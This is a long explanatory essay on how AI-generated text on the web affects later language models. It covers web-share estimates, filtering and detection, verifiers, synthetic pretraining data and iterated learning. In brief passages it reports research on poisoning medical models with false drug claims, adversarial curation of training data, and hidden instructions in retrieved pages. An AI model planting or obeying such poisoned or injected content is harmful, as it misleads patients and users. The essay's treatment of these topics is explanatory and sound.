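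The result, published in *Nature Medicine*, concerns deliberate data poisoning, not model collapse. Accidental errors would probably be more scattered and have less effect per page. But the study shows that a huge amount of accurate text on other subjects doesn't dilute a false claim about a particular drug. Only other text about that drug can compete with it, and there may not be much. A chart in the supplement to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* shows that the names of specific medications are among the rarest medical terms in The Pile. Rare subjects like these are therefore the most exposed to a few false pages, and they are also likely to be lost first in a chain of models.

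### Weighing sources, abstaining and looking things up

After pretraining, developers can train a chatbot to prefer reliable sources, admit ignorance, or search before answering. Kalai and colleagues agree that training at this stage reduces some errors, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. They also point out that a program could avoid hallucination by answering a fixed list of questions from a database and replying "I don't know" to everything else. Their lower limit on errors applies to models whose probabilities match the pretraining text, and developers can train a model to depart from those probabilities. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) is also optimistic.

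Better reasoning helps with only some errors. DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the letter D in "DEEPSEEK", while DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and counted correctly. Reasoning cannot recover a birthday that is missing from the training text, so the model has to abstain or look it up.

Benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models, have given them a reason not to encourage models to answer "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine scored answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for abstaining. A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns a tenth of a point on average, so a model that always guesses will outscore an equally capable one that abstains when uncertain.

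"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes that each question state how confident the model should be before it answers. If the threshold is *t*, a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, and "I don't know" scores zero. At a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points. A model that is 80% sure would lose one point on average by answering, so it does better to abstain. In a chain of models, abstaining would keep a false guess out of the next training set, but it would not bring back the missing fact.

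Weighing sources is harder to test, but a large medical study suggests that models have been poor at it. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* describes the study, which appeared in *The Lancet Digital Health* in February 2026. Researchers gave nine models more than a million prompts containing false medical claims. Some prompts were hospital discharge notes with one invented recommendation, such as drinking cold milk for bleeding caused by an inflamed oesophagus. Several models accepted that advice as ordinary guidance. Eyal Klang, who co-led the study, said that a claim's wording influenced the models more than its accuracy did.

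The researchers placed the false claims in prompts, so they did not measure how models weigh sources during training. The models they tested may also have improved since. HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren’t immune to medical misinformation* gives larger totals for the same study (20 models and 3.4 million prompts) and stresses that models can learn to tell the difference. In October 2026, Mount Sinai announced another study, in which safety prompts helped models make safer clinical choices.

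Even a model that has the relevant knowledge may not apply it. *When Helpfulness Backfires* reports that models do not reliably refuse requests for medical misinformation, even when they contain enough information to recognise the request as false. Anyone can then publish the misinformation, and a later model may train on it.

A model that looks things up can still find a fact it has lost, if the original page survives. But *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*, a 2026 review, warns that retrieval alone does not make medical answers reliable. A retrieved page may, for example, contain hidden instructions that change the model's behaviour. A search may also return a page that another model wrote, in which case the model would be checking its answer against a copy of the same mistake.

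A check works better when it uses a source that people built separately from the training text. Alber and colleagues compared their models' answers with biomedical knowledge graphs, which are databases of relationships between things such as drugs and diseases. This caught 91.9% of the harmful content, although about one in five flagged statements was a false alarm. Such a database can only confirm what someone has entered in it, so it would help little with the dizziness until someone had entered the nurse's observation.

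## How much generated text reaches training data

In most experiments on chains of models, researchers decided how much generated text went into each training set. A developer who trains on web text has less control. The amount depends on how much of the web models wrote, and on which pages remain after a selection process that discards most of what a crawler collects.

### Estimates for the web

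Published estimates of AI-written content on the web range from 10% to 74%. The lowest is from *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), produced for the Pew Research Center, an American research organisation. The highest is from *74% of New Webpages Include AI Content (Study of 900k Pages)* (Law, 2025), produced for Ahrefs, which sells search marketing tools. *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, by the marketing firm Graphite, falls between these, as do two academic studies. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) counted pages, and *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) counted whole websites.

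| Study | Population | Test for AI text | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages crawled in July 2026 | Significant signs of AI writing or editing | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | The subset dated after ChatGPT's release | The same | 35% |
| He and Govindan | English websites with at least 15 pages of usable prose, January to July 2026 | Mostly AI | 21% |
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages in all languages with at least 500 characters of main text, August 2026 | Any AI writing or editing | 24% |
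| Graphite | English articles published in early 2026 | Mostly AI | 50% |
| Law | New English pages, one per website, April 2025 | Any AI text | 74% |

The Ahrefs figure is so high partly because a page counted if it had a single AI-written passage. Only 2.5% of the pages appeared to be entirely AI-written. Law gives no error rate for Ahrefs' detector. Graphite's figure replaces an earlier one, which was based on 65,000 pages according to Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025). The page for that earlier study, *More Articles Are Now Created by AI Than Humans*, now gives a sample of 43,000 and refers readers to the newer version. The newer study averages three detectors over 55,400 articles, and its estimates are 3.3 percentage points lower on average.

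Pew's two figures differ because the web contains many old pages. If about a quarter of the pages crawled in July 2026 appeared after ChatGPT's release, and 35% of those show signs of AI, they make up about 9% of the whole crawl. False positives on older pages would account for most of the remaining percentage point. But according to the Pew Research Center's methodology, only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date, and they are not a random subset, so the 35% applies only to new pages with dates.

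Another gap is harder to explain. Visokay and colleagues estimate that 33% of English-only pages contain AI text, over three times Pew's figure, although both teams used the same detector, Open Pangram, on crawls a month apart. Visokay's team left out pages with little text, but that explains only part of the difference. About 58% of all captured pages met their length requirement, so even if none of the others contained AI text, the share would still be about 19%. Visokay's team also corrected for AI text that detectors miss, and the two teams prepared and scored the pages differently.

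The studies also report different trends. In Graphite's data, the AI-generated share of new articles has stayed near 50% since early 2025. Over roughly the same period, the share of all pages with AI text in Visokay and colleagues' study rose by 8.1 percentage points a year, up from 4.6 points a year before that. Both can be true, because a steady share of new articles can still raise the overall share as old pages make up less of the web, and because articles are only one kind of page. By August 2026, AI text appeared on about 30% of pages on .com sites but only 6% on .edu and .gov sites. It was most common on sites that few others link to, such as small-business sites.

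### From the crawl to the training set

*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a model from the Allen Institute for AI, gives counts for each step between the web and the training set. To see how these steps affect generated text, suppose a clinic publishes a chatbot-written leaflet about a drug that makes a few elderly patients dizzy, but the leaflet doesn't mention the dizziness. A nurse describes the dizziness in a post on a professional forum.

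Common Crawl collects only publicly accessible pages. If the forum requires a login, the crawl misses the post but collects the leaflet.

The Olmo developers began with 252.6 billion documents from 104 web crawls. They removed spam, non-English pages, pages of unsuitable length, and pages with too many symbols or too much repetition, which left 38.8 billion documents. A fluent model-written leaflet easily passes these filters, because they test the form of a text and not its accuracy or authorship.

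*Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) examined text that opponents of AI had published to spoil training data. It shows that a text's form strongly affects whether it passes the filters for FineWeb, a large public dataset of web text. The filters kept 1.6% of the spoiled text that resembled technical documentation and 0.3% of genuine technical documentation, because the same formatting rule removed most of both. They kept 96.7% of machine-made pages whose generator had learned from modern web text, compared with about a third of ordinary crawled pages in a suitable language.

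Next, the Olmo developers deleted exact copies, which cut the collection to 12.8 billion documents, and then near-copies, which cut it to 9.8 billion. This stops a content farm from filling the training set with one article posted on a thousand sites, though reworded versions stay in. From each group of near-copies, the developers kept the most recently crawled version, so a chatbot's light edit of an old page can replace the human original.

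A small program then scored each remaining page for quality. Such programs select pages that resemble a chosen set of good examples, as *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) explains. For Olmo 3, the good examples included answers that people had written on a Reddit forum and several collections of chatbot conversations and model-written instructions. The bad examples were ordinary web pages. The design comes from an earlier dataset called DCLM. *Train a Unified Multimodal Data Quality Classifier with Synthetic Data* (2025) describes DCLM's good examples as model-generated. A scoring program trained this way may favour pages that read like a chatbot's answers.

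Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, found a similar bias in three other scoring programs. They instructed a language model to rewrite 100,000 web documents in the style of Wikipedia without changing the information. All three programs gave the rewritten versions higher scores on average. For 5% to 7% of documents, depending on the program, the new version passed a cut-off that the original had failed. The leaflet may likewise outscore the nurse's hurried post, even though the post's information is more valuable.

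Finally, the developers decided how much of each kind of text to use. They repeated some high-scoring pages, left out many low-scoring ones, and gave mathematics and computer code extra weight. To choose the proportions, they trained many small models on different mixtures and looked for the mixture with the best predicted average result on a set of test tasks. If no task depends on knowledge of rare drug side effects, this procedure does not favor pages about them. In the end, about one in 80 of the original web documents contributed to training.

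Generated text's share of pages can differ from its share of training tokens in either direction. If 10% of the pages in a collection are generated and they are half as long as the others, they supply 5.3% of the tokens. If they score well and the developer uses each of them twice and the others once, their share returns to 10%.

Training sets also lag behind the web. Olmo 3 draws on 104 Common Crawl crawls, the last from December 2024, a year before the model came out. Judging by the growth rates in Visokay and colleagues' study, about 16% of English-only pages contained AI text by then. Common Crawl publishes a crawl roughly once a month, so at most about 25 of the 104 can date from after ChatGPT's release. Most of Olmo 3's web text was probably still written by people.

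### Detecting generated text

None of these steps identifies who or what wrote a page, but a developer could add a detector for that purpose. Some detectors rely on generated text being unusually predictable to language models. Binoculars, for example, compares how predictable a passage is to two closely related models, which helps it allow for subjects that are predictable whoever writes about them. Others, including Open Pangram, are trained on labelled examples of human and AI writing.

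Every detector has to trade false alarms against misses. In a benchmark cited by He and Govindan, reducing the false alarms of the detector Binoculars from 5% of human texts to 1% raised its misses from 20% of generated texts to 27%. Short passages are harder to detect, and in another test Binoculars missed 20% of generated texts with 128 tokens but only 4% of those with 256. Visokay and colleagues found that it caught only 15% of generated text in languages other than English. Graphite reports average error rates below 2% for three commercial detectors, but it did not test them on AI drafts that a person had edited.

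Suppose a crawl contains a billion pages, a tenth of them generated, and a developer deletes every page that a detector flags. If the detector wrongly flags 1% of human-written pages and misses 27% of generated ones, the developer deletes 73 million generated pages and 9 million human-written ones. The generated share of the remaining pages falls from 10% to about 3%, but the 9 million lost pages outnumber all the Wikipedia and Wikibooks documents in the Olmo 3 collection. In an older crawl of the same size where only 1% of pages are generated, the same detector would flag 7.3 million generated pages and 9.9 million human-written ones, so most of the deleted pages would be human-written.

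Detectors also make more mistakes with some kinds of human writing than with others. A system built by He and Govindan classed a site that hosts the Bible as machine-written, because the Bible appears so often in training data that its text is highly predictable to language models. Myakala and colleagues found a similar problem with SynthSentry, which compares each batch of text with older human writing by the variety of its vocabulary, how quickly its rare phrases thin out, and how much its predictability differs across three small language models. A simple threshold meant to flag 5% of human text flagged 21% of encyclopedic, legal and clinical samples. Setting the threshold with a separate set of human samples brought the rate to between 4% and 7% for every type. Most of the samples came from templates, not real documents, so the rates for real clinical notes could be quite different.

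Myakala and colleagues also tested what happens when a developer deletes too much. They placed eight invented facts in a small collection that was 70% synthetic, then removed the most suspicious parts first. Removing up to 60% of the collection did not affect how many facts a model learned from the rest. Removing 75% deleted invented facts too, and in one version of the test the model recalled only six of the eight, down from all eight.

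Provenance records, which show where a text came from, avoid some of these errors. The simplest is the crawl date, since a page archived in 2019 cannot contain text from ChatGPT. For newer pages, the date doesn't show whether a person or a model wrote the text. Some AI companies could add a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that a program can detect, but this would identify only text from models that use one.

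Even a perfect record of authorship would not show whether a page is accurate. If the nurse had used a chatbot to tidy up her post, a developer who deleted all AI-edited text would lose a new observation while keeping mistaken pages that people had written by hand.

### When models share a web

The chains in the earlier experiments mostly had a single line of descent. On the web, models from different companies can learn from one another's text, so in principle one model could supply what another had lost. *LLM Web Dynamics* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) simulated this with three models from Meta, DeepSeek and Mistral, starting with a collection of 20 posts about cryptocurrencies. In each round, every model read a random half of the posts and wrote one sentence about the future of Bitcoin, and did this 40 times. One answer from each model was then added to the collection.

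The models' answers initially expressed different views. After 60 rounds, the distance in meaning between their average answers had fallen by about three quarters, and each model's own 40 answers had become nearly identical to one another. The original 20 posts remained in the collection but made up only a tenth of it.

Wang and colleagues had the models read the posts before answering but never retrained the models. The models therefore lost nothing they had learned in training, so this was not model collapse in the strict sense. Each model read half of everything in every round, so they also worked from increasingly similar material. The result is more relevant to chatbots that search the web before they answer. If their answers go back onto the web, answers from different companies' chatbots could converge without any new evidence.

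### Evidence from released models

Released models kept improving through 2026, including in mathematics and programming, while AI text spread to about a quarter of web pages. This is good evidence against the fear that generated text on the web would soon make new models generally worse.

Training experiments also provide some direct evidence. For its *FineWeb* dataset, Hugging Face trained 192 models with 1.8 billion parameters each, two on each crawl. Phrases typical of ChatGPT, such as "delve" and "rich tapestry", became much more common in crawls made after its release, but models trained on the most recent crawls still did well on benchmarks. The developers concluded that synthetic text did not seem to do drastic harm and might even help, though they weren't sure this would hold for much larger training runs. Their crawls ended around early 2024, when only about 7% of .com pages contained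 AI text, according to Visokay and colleagues.

Generated text could be harming language models even though released models have improved. Developers were also building larger models, selecting data more carefully and training on problems with checkable answers, and the gains from these changes could hide a loss like the one in the regression examples, where contaminated data limited the benefit of collecting more. To measure such a loss, a developer would have to train two otherwise identical models, one with the generated pages and one with an equal amount of new human text.

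Human text from before 2022 also remains available, so current models draw on a stock that took decades to build. Dan Klein, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, asked in Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) what would sustain the models if people stopped producing knowledge independently of them.

Benchmark scores are a poor measure of rare knowledge. A new model could do better than its predecessor on every medical exam and still have lost the information about the dizziness, because no exam covers it. To detect such losses, researchers would need to test successive models that differ only in the age of their training text, using questions about facts that appear on only a handful of old pages.

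## When generated text improves a model

Developers also add generated text to training sets on purpose, and it often improves the resulting model. This is compatible with the theory of collapse, in which a chain of models that only copy can lose information but cannot gain any. A verifier, such as a proof checker, a software test or an expert, uses information the model lacks to tell correct output from incorrect. If a verifier decides which outputs stay in the training set, some of that information reaches the next model.

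### Generate, check, keep, retrain

Suppose a model gets 30% of 1,000 questions right. One round of the loop then goes as follows:

1. The model generates an answer to each question, of which 300 are correct and 700 are wrong.
2. The verifier checks the answers. It passes 95% of the correct ones and 5% of the wrong ones, or 285 correct answers and 35 wrong ones.
3. The developer keeps these 320 answers and discards the rest. About 89% of the kept answers are correct.
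4. The developer retrains the model on the kept answers, and the next round begins.

No individual answer got better. The gain comes from discarding 665 wrong answers that the model could not pick out by itself.

Each check multiplies the ratio of correct to wrong answers by 19, because 95% is 19 times 5%. The ratio starts at 3 to 7 and rises to about 8 to 1. If the retrained model is as accurate as the answers it learned from, a second round raises the ratio to about 155 to 1, or 99.4% correct. This assumes the verifier's mistakes are random. If it passes the same kinds of wrong answer every time, the second check removes almost nothing and accuracy stays near 89%.

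Selection can also shrink the tail of the distribution. Suppose half the questions are easy, with 55% of answers correct, and half are hard, with 5% correct. The average is still 30%, and 89% of the kept answers are still correct. But only about 48 of the 320 kept answers concern hard questions, and half of those are wrong, which a developer who looked only at the average would miss.

A filter also can only select from the text the model generates. If none of the generated drug reports mentions dizziness, even a perfect verifier cannot select one that does.

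### How good the verifier must be

A verifier can make many mistakes and still be useful. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, calculated how many wrong answers the generator can produce before selection fails. Their theory covers questions with two possible answers. Let *p* be the share of generated answers that are wrong, φ the chance that the verifier passes a correct answer, and ψ the chance that it passes a wrong one. The kept answers then contain correct and wrong ones in the ratio (1 − *p*)φ to *p*ψ. Correct answers are in the majority as long as *p* is below the breakdown point,

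*p*\* = 1 / (1 + ψ/φ).

| Correct answers passed | Wrong answers passed | Breakdown point |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% (no checking) | 50% |
| 100% | 50% | 67% |
| 95% | 5% | 95% |
| 100% | 0% | 100% |

Feng and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and a simple linear classifier, a model trained on the kept answers matches the best possible classifier if *p* is below this point. Above it, the model gets every answer backwards. With limited data, the change is gradual rather than sudden, and adding more data can make the model worse. In one simulation with a weak verifier, training on about 10,000 kept examples worked better than training on more.

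They also tested selection on a task with exact answers, computing the eigenvalues of a matrix (numbers that describe how it stretches space). A small model trained on 200,000 examples came within 1% of the right answer 20% of the time. When it produced 50 candidates for each matrix, at least one was that close 60% of the time. The candidate it rated most probable was that close only 19% of the time, so the model often failed to identify a good answer it had produced.

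Feng and colleagues then trained new models on up to ten million of the generated answers. Without a verifier, even ten million answers produced a worse model than the one that had written them. With a perfect verifier, accuracy nearly doubled. The new model outperformed the old one once the breakdown point reached about 0.65, which corresponds to a verifier that passes every correct answer and about 54% of the wrong ones.

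### Convergence on the verifier's estimate

Repeated selection gradually moves a model towards whatever the verifier accepts. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proves this for linear regression, the method used earlier to estimate the prices of flats. The verifier has its own estimate of the true formula, which the paper calls its knowledge centre. It accepts a generated price if it is close enough to the price given by that estimated formula, and it gives only yes-or-no feedback.

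Suppose the true price is £5,000 per square metre, the model's estimate is £4,500 and the verifier's is £5,100. If each round closes a fifth of the gap between the model and the verifier, the model's estimate rises to £4,620 after one round and £4,999 after eight. It then passes the true price and settles at £5,100. The final error of £100 is smaller than the original £500, but the developer would get a more accurate estimate by stopping after eight rounds. If the verifier's estimate were £5,700, the model would end up less accurate than it started.

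The same trade-off appears within a single round. Filtering discards outlying values, which reduces random error but introduces the verifier's bias. Yi and colleagues prove that the model converges on the verifier's estimate if the number of accepted examples per round grows without limit. A stricter verifier speeds up convergence without changing the end point. Without a verifier, the estimate doesn't move toward any particular value, so larger samples can stop the error from growing but cannot reduce it.

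Yi and colleagues also tested the loop on a model that draws handwritten digits, which they first trained on only 500 real images. In each of 40 rounds, a verifier trained on 60,000 real images kept the most realistic tenth of the generated pictures of each digit. Selecting within each digit kept easy digits from crowding out the others. The final pictures scored 21.2 on a measure of distance from real images, close to the 17.6 of a model trained on all 60,000. Without filtering, quality fell badly, and with weaker verifiers it levelled off early or declined. The successful loop still depended on human data, because the verifier passed on part of what it had learned from the 60,000 images.

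The amount of data per round also matters. *Spend Wisely* (2025) reports that performance improved at first and then declined when each round used the same amount of filtered data. Performance usually held up better when the amount increased from round to round.

### When the verifier shares the model's errors

A verifier that learned from the same text as the model may have the same gaps. Suppose a language model checks reports about the drug, and most of the pages it learned from call the drug harmless. If it passes 95% of the reports that leave out dizziness and only 5% of those that mention it, one round cuts the share of reports mentioning dizziness from one in 1,000 to about one in 19,000. This is worse than copying without a check, which would have left the expected share unchanged. Shared errors can also hide the damage, as with the code model whose ratings of its own programs rose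 while the programs got worse.

A more capable model is not necessarily a better verifier. Feng and colleagues had Llama 2 write summaries of news articles, then compared training on three selections of them: a random selection, the summaries most predictable to Llama 3, and those most predictable to Llama 2 itself. Llama 3 was better at writing summaries, but its selection worked no better than the random one. Llama 2's selection gave better results. Feng and colleagues think these summaries were easier to learn from. They also note that the generator had not trained on many of the articles, which therefore brought in new information.

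The best selection method compared each generated summary with one written by a professional. A model trained on the best-scoring eighth of the generated summaries did better than one trained on human summaries of all the articles. That result may overstate the method's benefit, because the researchers used the same measure of word overlap for selection and testing. The method also required a human summary of every article.

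Feng and colleagues recommend estimating the breakdown point before training. For example, a developer could ask an expert to grade a few hundred outputs, then count how many of the correct ones and how many of the wrong ones the verifier passes.

Working systems often combine several kinds of check. *NeMo Data Designer* (Greco, Mulepati and colleagues, 2026) describes an NVIDIA tool that passes generated records through validators and judges. A validator can run a fixed test, such as checking whether a database query is valid, while a judge is a language model that scores quality. Judges are more flexible but also more likely to share the generator's errors.

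### Correcting and choosing

Instead of discarding a bad output, a developer can repair it. Gillman, Freeman and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Correcting Self-Consuming Loops for Generative Model Training*, analysed a loop in which each model trains on the original human data plus corrected output from the previous model. They represent correction as a mixture of the model's distribution, *p*, and that of the best model of its kind, *p*\*:

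(*p* + γ*p*\*) / (1 + γ).

A strength γ of 0 means no correction, and a strength of 1 gives the two distributions equal weight. Apart from sampling error, correction divides the share of the model's error that can carry over to the next round by 1 + γ. If 90% carries over each round without correction, 35% of the original error remains after ten rounds. With γ at 1, 45% carries over each round, and 0.03% remains after ten.

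The guarantee holds only if the model starts close to the best one and the amount of synthetic data is limited. It also assumes an ideal corrector, which would need to have the answer already. In practice, Gillman and colleagues used a physics simulator to correct generated human movements. After 50 rounds without correction, the model generated movements that did not follow its instructions or the laws of physics. With correction, it did not collapse, even with as much synthetic data as real data.

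Correcting a model's text can add information that the model would never have written, which selecting among its outputs cannot do. For example, an editor who knows that a drug can cause dizziness can add this to a leaflet that leaves it out.

People also select generated material without meaning to train anything. The image generator Midjourney offers four pictures for each request, and the user picks one to enlarge. A public dataset called JourneyDB contains only pictures that users picked. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) showed that retraining on material selected this way gradually makes a model produce what people prefer, much as deliberate training on human ratings does.

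Suppose people choose from a large number of drug leaflets each round and are twice as likely to pick a reassuring one as a cautious one. The ratio of reassuring to cautious leaflets doubles every round. If it starts at 1 to 1, it exceeds 1,000 to 1 after ten rounds, regardless of which kind is accurate. Ferbach and colleagues prove that, without human data, the model ends up producing only the outputs that people rate highest.

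Adding real data limits this drift. When each choice is among four options, the researchers' guarantee holds if the selected synthetic data makes up less than a quarter of each training set. In an experiment with small photographs, the researchers kept the generated pictures that a separate classifier labeled most confidently. Some categories crowded out others, even though the selection rule was not based on category. When two thirds of the training data was real, the categories stayed balanced and the classifier's average confidence still rose.

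Real data protects less well against deliberate manipulation. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) found that adding a limited amount of real data did not stop an attacker who had tampered with the selection of generated data.

### Gains without a verifier

Some models improve after training on their own unfiltered text. In *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From*, Alemohammad, Chen and colleagues (2026) had small language models generate text without prompts, then gently fine-tuned them on about five million tokens of that text. Qwen2.5-0.5B improved on tests of reasoning, mathematics and code, though some of the gains soon faded. Llama-3.2-1B improved only on multiple-choice comprehension and got worse at code.

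Alemohammad and colleagues think this training brings out abilities a model already has, without adding knowledge. Text from the same model helped most, and text from a larger, more capable model with a different training history helped less. In tests with Pythia, another family of models, exact recall of training passages fell by more than 95% while general ability held steady or improved. That may be good for privacy, but it is also a reason to test whether rare facts survive. The experiment covered only one round of generated text, so it is not evidence that models would keep improving over many rounds.

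A model can also learn something new from another model's text. Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2026), in *What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Other's Outputs?*, studied models that shared some training data but also had private data. Training on one another's output exposed the models to concepts they had missed, but also tended to make them more alike. For example, a hospital's model trained on private records of dizziness could pass information from those records to other models, though the information would still come from the patients and the people who kept the records.

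### Rewriting human text on purpose

Developers now use synthetic text on a large scale in pretraining, and they produce most of it by having a model rewrite human documents. The model might turn a badly organised web page into clear prose or into questions and answers. In principle the facts still come from the original page, although the model can add mistakes or leave out details.

Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained more than 1,000 models to find out when generated text helps. The models had up to 3 billion parameters and trained on up to 200 billion tokens. At the larger data sizes, models trained on one third model-rewritten text and two thirds ordinary web text reached the same accuracy in predicting held-out text five to ten times faster than models trained on web text alone. Training on rewritten text alone was no faster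 than training on web text. The best share of rewritten text was usually around 30%, though it varied with the style of rewriting, model size and the amount of data.

The original documents mattered more than the size of the rewriting model. Rewrites by an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model worked better than those by a 3-billion-parameter one, but a 70-billion-parameter model gave no further improvement. Training only on textbooks that a model wrote from keywords and outlines, without a source document, worked notably worse than training on web text. When these textbooks made up a third of the training data, they became useful after about 20 billion tokens.

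These results suggest that synthetic data doesn't always harm a model. But Kang and colleagues compared the mixtures with unfiltered web text, so part of the gain may come from cleaning up bad pages. They also tested only one generation, and their measure of prediction is a weak test of whether a model knows rare facts. The synthetic text had a slightly narrower vocabulary than the web text.

Rewriting can also get more training value from a small supply of human text. In *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, Yu and Xiong (2026) trained their generators with rewards for quality, faithfulness to the source and usefulness in training. The resulting text made the human documents worth 3.4 to 5.2 times as many tokens as repeating them did. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) compared prompts, generators and source texts, then used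 the best combination to produce a public dataset of 486 billion tokens.

Commercial developers generate text on an even larger scale. The company DatologyAI generated more than 8 trillion tokens for Trinity Large, a 400-billion-parameter model, and about 6.5 trillion of them were rewritten web text. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) says the model trained on 17 trillion tokens drawn from a 20-trillion-token mixture. The report does not give the synthetic share, but if all the generated text went into the mixture, at least 40% of the mixture was synthetic.

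A model can even train entirely on synthetic text if that text is based on good sources. *It's All Training* (2026), a study led by the company PleIAs, started from about 58,000 Wikipedia articles and generated almost 80 billion tokens of questions, answers and reasoning. A 600-million-parameter model trained on this material scored 11 to 17 points higher than similar models trained with nearly the same amount of computing on Wikipedia or educational web documents.

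The model's knowledge was largely limited to those articles. The researchers asked a larger model from the same project about subjects the articles covered, and 82% of its checkable statements were correct. On other subjects, it declined to answer 67% of the time, and when it did answer, 62% of its checkable statements were correct. A comparable model trained on web text declined only 7% of the time and was right 81% of the time, because its training text covered more subjects. PleIAs had included examples of refusing and hedging in the training data, so its model often declined where it might otherwise have guessed. Generating more text from the same articles would not have taught it the missing facts.

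### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics is the strongest case for learning from generated text, because a program can check a proof mechanically. The author writes the proof in a formal language, and a proof checker such as Lean tests whether every step follows from the axioms, definitions and earlier steps. The checker rejects the proof if any step fails this test, even if the rest looks convincing.

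In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*^*n* + *b*^*n* = *c*^*n* when *n* is greater than 2. According to Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (November 2026), dozens of AI agents wrote the proof in 11 days under one researcher. Andrew Wiles had already proved the theorem in the 1990s, but the agents had to write out a very long argument in full detail, and the proof checker determined whether they had succeeded.

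Such a strict verifier is more valuable on harder problems. Suppose only one attempt in 10,000 is correct. A proof checker rejects the other 9,999. A verifier that passes 95% of correct attempts and 5% of wrong ones would let through about 500 wrong attempts, and probably the correct one, with no way to tell them apart. Developers can add checked proofs to the training set in any number of rounds without introducing false steps.

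A proof checker also lets a model make discoveries without new data about the world. Axioms already determine their consequences, so a model can find a theorem that nobody has written down and then confirm it with the checker. Reasoning from old drug leaflets, however, could not establish that a new drug makes elderly patients dizzy.

Even in mathematics, people still have to confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended, since a program can correctly prove the wrong statement. The checker also does not measure whether a result is interesting or whether its proof helps anyone understand it. A loop that kept every valid proof could still drift towards easy theorems and a few familiar methods, making its output less varied even though it remained correct.

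Software can be checked almost as reliably as mathematics, but a test covers only the cases its author thought of. A program can pass every test and still fail when a customer enters an unusual date.

### Fields where checking is slow

Most fields contain some questions that a program can settle and others that need a person, a record or a long wait.

| Field | What a program can check quickly | What takes longer |
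|---|---|---|
| History | Whether a quotation appears in a digitised archive | Whether the document is genuine and what its author meant |
| Law | Whether a cited case exists | Whether a court will accept the argument |
| Medicine | Whether a dose calculation is correct | Whether the treatment suits this patient |
| Craft | Whether a part has the right dimensions | Whether a repair will last |

In history, checking generated text depends on which records have survived. If a fire destroyed a town's only tax register, a model can produce a plausible figure for the town's population, but neither a program nor a historian can compare it with the register. Even when records exist, experts may disagree about what they mean.

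A court may take years to rule on a legal argument, and another court may decide differently. A change in the law can also make a correct answer wrong, so a developer can't check an answer once and reuse it indefinitely.

Clinical judgement often depends on events that are rare or far in the future. If a drug makes one patient in 1,000 dizzy, doctors need to observe about 3,000 patients to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. Someone must then work out whether the drug caused the dizziness, since elderly people become dizzy for many other reasons.

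In crafts, a mistake may take years to show. A cement repair to an old brick wall can look sound for several winters before trapped damp damages the bricks. An experienced builder may recognise the problem at once, but a program cannot test the repair unless somebody has recorded what happened to similar walls.

Expert checking is also slow. At five minutes per answer, a doctor would need about 83,000 hours to check a million answers, or roughly 45 years of full-time work. Developers therefore often use quicker substitutes, such as ratings from non-experts or from another model. The result from Yi and colleagues suggests that repeated training will move the model towards whatever those raters accept. The nurse's report of dizziness would have a good chance of being kept if the raters had seen such patients or could consult their records, but not if they had read only the same leaflets as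 the model.

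## How human knowledge survives being copied

The experts who check a model's answers learned most of what they know from other people. A doctor has personally tested very little of medicine and learned the rest from teachers and textbooks, which mostly passed on what others had taught. If copying loses information, human knowledge should also decay, and sometimes it has. Where it has lasted, people usually did something besides copy it, such as use it and notice when it failed.

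### Chains of learners

Iterated learning is a chain in which each learner learns from what the previous learner produced. The psychologist Frederic Bartlett studied such chains in 1932. He asked people to memorise a story or a picture and reproduce it, then gave each reproduction to the next person. Smith (2025) writes in the encyclopedia entry *Iterated Learning* that linguists rediscovered the method in the late 1990s and used it to study how languages evolve.

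*Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2007) analyzes the long-run behavior of these chains when every learner is Bayesian. A Bayesian learner starts with a prior, which is a probability for each hypothesis before seeing any evidence, and then raises the probability of hypotheses that explain the evidence well. If each learner picks a hypothesis at random in proportion to these updated probabilities and produces evidence for the next learner, the chain gradually loses what the first person knew. After enough links, the chance that a learner holds a given hypothesis equals its prior probability, regardless of where the chain started.

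For example, suppose nurses start out assuming that a new drug has an 80% chance of being safe for elderly patients and a 20% chance of making them dizzy. The first nurse knows that the drug causes dizziness. Each later nurse hears one anecdote from the nurse before, which fits that nurse's belief 90% of the time. The second nurse has a 37% chance of believing that the drug is safe, the third 57% and the sixth 77%. The figure eventually settles at 80%, the same as the starting assumption.

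The share of nurses who think the drug is safe settles at 80% because of how often a belief changes as it passes from one nurse to another. A nurse who hears from someone who thinks the drug causes dizziness has a 37.4% chance of concluding that it is safe, while a nurse who hears from someone who thinks it is safe has a 9.4% chance of concluding the opposite. These changes balance when 37.4/(37.4 + 9.4), or 80%, of nurses think the drug is safe. If nurses shared more anecdotes per conversation, the share would move more slowly but still settle at 80%.

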